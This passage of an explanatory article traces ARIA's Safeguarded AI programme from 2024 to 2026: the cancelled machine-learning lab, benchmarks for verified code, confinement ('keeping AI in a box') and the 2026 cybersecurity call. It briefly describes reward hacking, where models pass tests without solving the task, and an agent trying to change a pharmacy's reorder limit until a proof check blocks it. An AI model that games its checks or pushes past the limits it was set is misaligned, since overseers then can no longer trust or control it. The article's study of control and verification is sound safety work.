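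Dalrymple said in the interview that progress was faster than he had expected. That is plausible for a plan written in early 2024, but less convincing for a call he opened in June 2025 and abandoned around three months later, since most of the 12 months of surprises had already happened by June. Inertia is the more likely explanation. His confidence in the laboratory had probably been falling for some time, but the competition continued until a colleague pointed out that he could end it.

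No public evidence supports the guess about incentives. A weak set of applicants could also explain why Dalrymple expected to select nobody, but he said it was because a dedicated team had become less valuable. Dougherty knew of at least one very promising venture that had formed with the grant in mind and did not seem to be giving up, which is slight evidence that there was someone worth funding.

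A larger gap in ARIA's explanation is that it covers only the technical objectives. Most of the application was about a non-profit with a board bound to the public interest, and better general models do not create one. They also do not provide the secrecy that Dalrymple had planned for the laboratory's work to limit misuse. TA1's tools were always going to be open source, but he now expected frontier companies to develop many of TA2's skills themselves, under their own security rules. He did not say in the interview whether this would make misuse more likely.

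### Would general models learn the language anyway?

Benchmark results in mid-2025 gave little support to ARIA's forecast. The newsletter issue that announced the TA2 call also covered VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a model had to write a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Given one attempt at each, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a good specification for 51.0% and a valid proof for only 3.6%. On CLEVER, a similar benchmark of 161 problems, every method tested struggled to produce fully verified programs.

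Both benchmarks were meant to fix weaknesses in FVAPPS, the earlier benchmark that Dougherty co-wrote. FVAPPS turned the tests for ordinary programming puzzles into Lean theorems for models to prove. Its main weakness was that specifications were incomplete. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model can then prove that its program meets the specification even though the program doesn't sort.

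The Vericoding study, later in 2025, gave models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of problems in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving. The two sets of problems differed, so the gap does not reflect the languages alone. It still suggests that good tools can greatly increase what a given model can prove, which favours ARIA's decision to put the £18 million into tools.

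Models have become far better at Lean since these scores were recorded, so the low proof rates of 2025 are no longer a reason to doubt that general models can learn formal proof. It is harder to say whether skill in Lean will carry over to a language that almost nobody has used.

Lean has a large public library of mathematics, Mathlib, and years of code and discussion for models to learn from. Even so, Dougherty wrote in the issue that reported the cancellation that Lean had been a "major pain point" for people using models to write proofs. The language and its library changed quickly, and models had been trained on little Lean compared with more popular languages. Dougherty added that the problem had been much worse a year or two earlier. TA1's language would start with no code or discussion for models to learn from, and it would keep changing while the teams built it. A reader asked Dougherty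 whether models might work better with a rarely used library in Python, which they handle very well, than with a rarely used language. If so, TA1's designers could help by making their tools available through a familiar language.

The new toolkit also differs from Lean in form. Models have mostly learned Lean from text files. Under the 2026 thesis, the toolkit stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that AI systems can search and edit directly. These objects may be easier for models to use, but experience with text files only partly prepares models to work with them.

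The best argument for ARIA's forecast is that a proof checker can make up for many of the missing examples. A company can let a model attempt millions of proofs, have the checker mark them, and train the model on the results. Dalrymple made part of this argument in the interview. Models trained on ordinary tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. A proof is much harder to fake because it has to cover every case.

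This works well for safety verification, where the checker can determine whether a certificate is valid. It works less well for specifications, because a model that writes its own can make them easy to satisfy, as in the sorting example. It hardly works at all for world-modelling, because a proof checker can't compare a world model with physical measurements, such as the timing of the lorries.

By May 2026 ARIA had some evidence that general models were overtaking plans to build specialist ones. In the new thesis, Ammann cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model produced working code but no proofs. Ammann also wrote that AI's ability to write software had outpaced people's ability to verify it, partly because proof tools were designed for humans. On this view,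 the cancelled laboratory would have trained AI to make better use of proof tools before any suited to AI existed.

The cancellation also removed the tools' main customer. TA2 was supposed to approve the requirements for TA1's software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. Dalrymple hoped that frontier companies would adopt the toolkit because they are eager for difficult new training tasks. Dougherty was less confident that commercial interest would lead to safety, and warned in the October issue that the venture capital pouring into formal methods, and Lean in particular, would not improve AI security by default, because somebody has to direct the tools at security problems. Frontier companies have good reasons to train models to prove software correct, but fewer to teach them about the supply of medicines to pharmacies.

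## A new director and a turn to cybersecurity, 2026

Dougherty's newsletter changed direction soon after the programme did. Dougherty renamed it "Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?" with the November and December 2025 issue, then "AI Security via Formal Methods" in spring 2026. Dougherty still liked the position paper behind the old title, but now found guaranteed safe AI "very scifi" and expected to achieve more through fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. Dougherty also objected to the word "guarantee" because it doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of defence among several, as in the Swiss cheese model of safety.

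Dougherty had a financial interest in the new subject. A funder Dougherty did not name was paying for communications and strategy work on AI security through formal methods, and backing the newsletter for six months. Dougherty also told readers to look for "ole q doc" on ARIA's announcement of its first opportunity seeds, which suggests that Dougherty was involved in a project ARIA was funding.

### Confinement and alignment

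Dougherty described the new focus as "keeping AI in a box", which researchers call confinement. Unlike alignment, which concerns an AI system's goals, confinement limits what the system can do, whatever its goals are.

A proof about confinement needs a much simpler specification. To stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, an engineer could try to prove that the process holding them can never open a network connection. This claim is about software, so it requires no model of human behaviour or definition of harm. In early 2026 Dougherty was delighted by muInference, which runs a minimal AI system on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

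In the pharmacy example, perfect confinement could ensure that the AI agent does nothing except send orders to the supplier, but the agent could still order too little. Catching that mistake requires a model of demand and deliveries, which is why Dalrymple's gatekeeper had one.

Confinement also has a world-spec gap. Dougherty's example is a side-channel attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from something the specification ignores, such as how long a calculation takes. Dougherty distinguished this gap from the "elicitation problem", the difficulty of finding out what people want a system to do and writing it down correctly. Dougherty thought someone should fund an organisation to work on elicitation alone.

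The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system of people and machines. Quinn wrote on LessWrong that her approach was a poor fit for alignment but suited much of AI security, such as building data centres that could withstand the most capable state attackers.

### Ammann takes over

In early 2026 Dalrymple stepped down as programme director and became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, succeeded him. On 30 April ARIA (2026) called the handover recent and said that Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. Its announcement of the change said that he had decided to move but didn't give a reason. ARIA says it deliberately limits directors' time because this forces them to cut projects that aren't working, and Dalrymple had just cut two large parts of his own plan.

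ARIA promised that the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. It expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

Dougherty reported the news in the first issue of 2026, under the heading "Long Live Safeguarded AI". Dougherty wrote that the programme had always been "controversial scifi", but had supported it almost from the start. Dougherty told readers to expect "aggressive AI security applications of formal methods" with Ammann in charge.

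That forecast was correct but not very risky, since ARIA had said much the same. The turn to security also began before Ammann took over. Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall in November 2025.

Dougherty and Dalrymple had different reasons for moving away from the original plan. Dalrymple thought AI was advancing too fast for it, but he remained confident in the underlying vision. Dougherty thought the vision itself was too speculative and its name too ambitious. ARIA therefore saw security as the first demonstration of a toolkit that would later serve power grids and supply chains, while Dougherty saw it as the main job.

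### The second thesis

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis to replace Dalrymple's. One reason for the change was again the speed of AI progress. The other was that ARIA no longer thought countries were likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers.

This second reason removes the central argument of the 2024 thesis, that a good demonstration could lead rivals to cooperate. Ammann's goal is "societal resilience", which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to break. This doesn't depend on rivals' cooperation, but it does much less to control the most powerful AI systems.

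| | Dalrymple's thesis, 2024 | Ammann's thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Make society more resilient as AI advances |
| Tools | TA1: languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates | TA1: a broader toolkit, designed for large numbers of AI agents |
| Machine learning | TA2: an £18 million laboratory | Dropped, with the money moved to TA1 |
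| Applications | TA3: physical industries such as energy | TA2: cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Result by the end | A proof of concept in at least one narrow domain | Demonstrations on important systems, and an open-source toolkit |

The gatekeeper's design, with its monitor and backup controller, survives as one possible application.

In his most ambitious comparison, Ammann likens the toolkit to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of most business databases. Many AI agents would each work on their own copy of a shared store of models and proofs. The store could reject a change that arrived without a valid proof. If two changes conflicted, the software would identify the rule they broke instead of the lines of text that differed. An agent that tried to lower the pharmacy's reorder level to two boxes would learn that it had broken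 the 5% limit. Lynch wanted something close to this in 2024, when Dougherty thought a modest first version could manage without it.

Some systems are too complicated for a conventional proof, so the thesis also relies on *neural certificates*. The classic model for these is the Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. In the simplest case, an engineer wants a system to settle at the state x = 0 and looks for a function V such that

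V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(next x) < V(x) for every other x.

If a controller halves the error x at each step, V(x) = x² works, because V falls to a quarter of its value each time. Nobody can write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but another network may be able to learn one. The checker then only has to confirm that the learned function has the required properties.

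Ammann set no dated milestones except the programme's planned finish at the end of 2027. Under the thesis, the programme will keep revising what counts as ambitious and may hold another applications call in 2027. This flexibility is sensible after AI progress overtook two earlier plans, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the programme is on schedule.

The tools were fully funded by May 2026, though fewer theorists were working on them. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. The active ones include those of Myers, Capucci, Staton and Hadzihasanovic.

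### A Y2K for software security

Dougherty had been calling for a large effort to harden software since the start of the year. A talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, prompted this. Carlini said that the company's Claude Opus model was better than he was at finding unknown security flaws. Dougherty declared a "draft" and told readers they were now conscripts.

Dougherty's precedent was Y2K, the effort before 2000 to fix software that stored years as two digits. Dougherty put its cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, a figure from Google's Gemini model, which cited Forbes. Everyone knew Y2K's deadline and agreed that the problem was real. Dougherty saw no such agreement about AI and doubted that anyone could raise similar resources.

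Dougherty's immediate advice, which didn't involve proofs, was to run coding agents in an endless loop, with one looking for flaws in important open-source software and another fixing them. Dougherty advised readers to work on their own copies of the software to avoid flooding volunteer maintainers with bad fixes. Dougherty was less enthusiastic about one popular way to automate the search, in which AI keeps improving the tools that feed unusual inputs to a program. Forall R&D had received funding to test the idea and got a negative result.

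In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) made the same comparison with Y2K to recruit applicants for ARIA's new funding. Ammann supported finding and fixing flaws but thought the work would never end, because better tools help attackers about as much as defenders, and defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

One of Ammann's examples was zlib, a file-compression library found on almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to translate it into Lean and prove that compressing any file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

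This result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the library is secure. The software can satisfy the theorem and still let an attacker send a tiny file that expands until it fills the computer's memory. Somebody has to think of that attack and add a limit to the specification. Ammann acknowledged that writing good specifications for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

### The cybersecurity call

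ARIA opened the call on 20 May 2026 with £20 million, reusing the label TA2 from Dalrymple's cancelled laboratory. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software and prove its main security properties. A single "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to try to break what they built. Suggested targets included the networks of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers.

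According to the call, defenders should have the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending data to a computer. These attacks succeed by driving software into a state its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the software stays within it, attackers have no such state to exploit.

This is true partly by definition, since ARIA excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimated that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It still valued a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, but it based that figure on an old estimate of the cost of cybercrime and a projection it called "naive".

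The evidence that verified software can withstand attack is better. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that built verified control software for vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a pilot. Expert attackers failed to break the verified software. Kathleen Fisher, who was responsible for HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Verification was expensive, however. The 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years to verify, and ARIA is betting that AI can do such work far more cheaply.

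The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing both results and planning. ARIA expected a team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. The schedule from September 2026 to November 2027 has room for about eight cycles, so computing could cost a team up to £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical grant.

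Short cycles let ARIA change targets as AI improves. Quinn had a similar idea for "microFROs", small research organisations that would form for a single project of 90 to 200 days and then disband, because five-year plans no longer made sense. ARIA's version is weakest in the week of attack. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, but it has to test all their systems in the same few days, while a real attacker could spend months on one.

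Dougherty announced the call in the April–May issue as "The Revenge of Safeguarded AI". Dougherty wrote the issue in a hurry to reach readers before a weekend hackathon, and promised to study the new thesis and discuss it further in the next issue.

ARIA received enough good proposals to exceed its plan, and it chose eight projects to share £22 million under the programme Dalrymple had founded. Their goals range from containing AI agents, which is the kind of work Dougherty had asked for, to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The average award of £2.75 million is about 17 times the average theory grant in 2024. ARIA then held another round for blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gave the closing date as 31 October and said that applicants would hear by 30 November, though ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody.

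The advertised sums now exceed the total budget. The four calls for tools and early applications came to £26.5 million, and the £18 million from the laboratory and the £22 million for security bring that to £66.5 million. ARIA still gives the total as £59 million. Either the advertised sums count some of the money twice or some teams received less than the calls offered.

### Will proofs improve AI security by default?

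In *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the issue that reported the laboratory's cancellation, Dougherty suspected that many companies working on AI for mathematics were seeking publicity in 2025 so they could sell software-checking products in 2026. Early in 2026, Dougherty asked whether progress in writing verified software would reach AI security at all, and proposed assuming that it would not, partly to provoke readers into proving the assumption wrong.

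Large AI companies soon began to use proof for security, though mostly that of ordinary software. In October, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, with more than three million lines of proof in Lean.

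Dougherty was too pessimistic about whether companies would apply automated proof to security, but these projects don't show that companies do so by default. Anthropic's project came from its Frontier Red Team, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI, so specialists had deliberately chosen a security problem. Neither project was mainly about confining AI, although AI systems also run on open-source libraries and benefit when those become safer.

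In May, ARIA said in its call that proofs about the layers beneath source code, such as compiled programs and processors, were not yet feasible with existing tools. Within six months, Anthropic and Theorem had proved properties of compiled code, and DeepMind had verified Signal's protections down to machine instructions. This is awkward for ARIA because frontier companies were again doing work that it had planned to pay others for, which was the reason Dalrymple gave for cancelling the laboratory. More proofs would not replace everything in the call, because ARIA is also paying independent attackers to look for what the specifications missed and putting the teams in touch with the operators of critical infrastructure, who would have to install the software.
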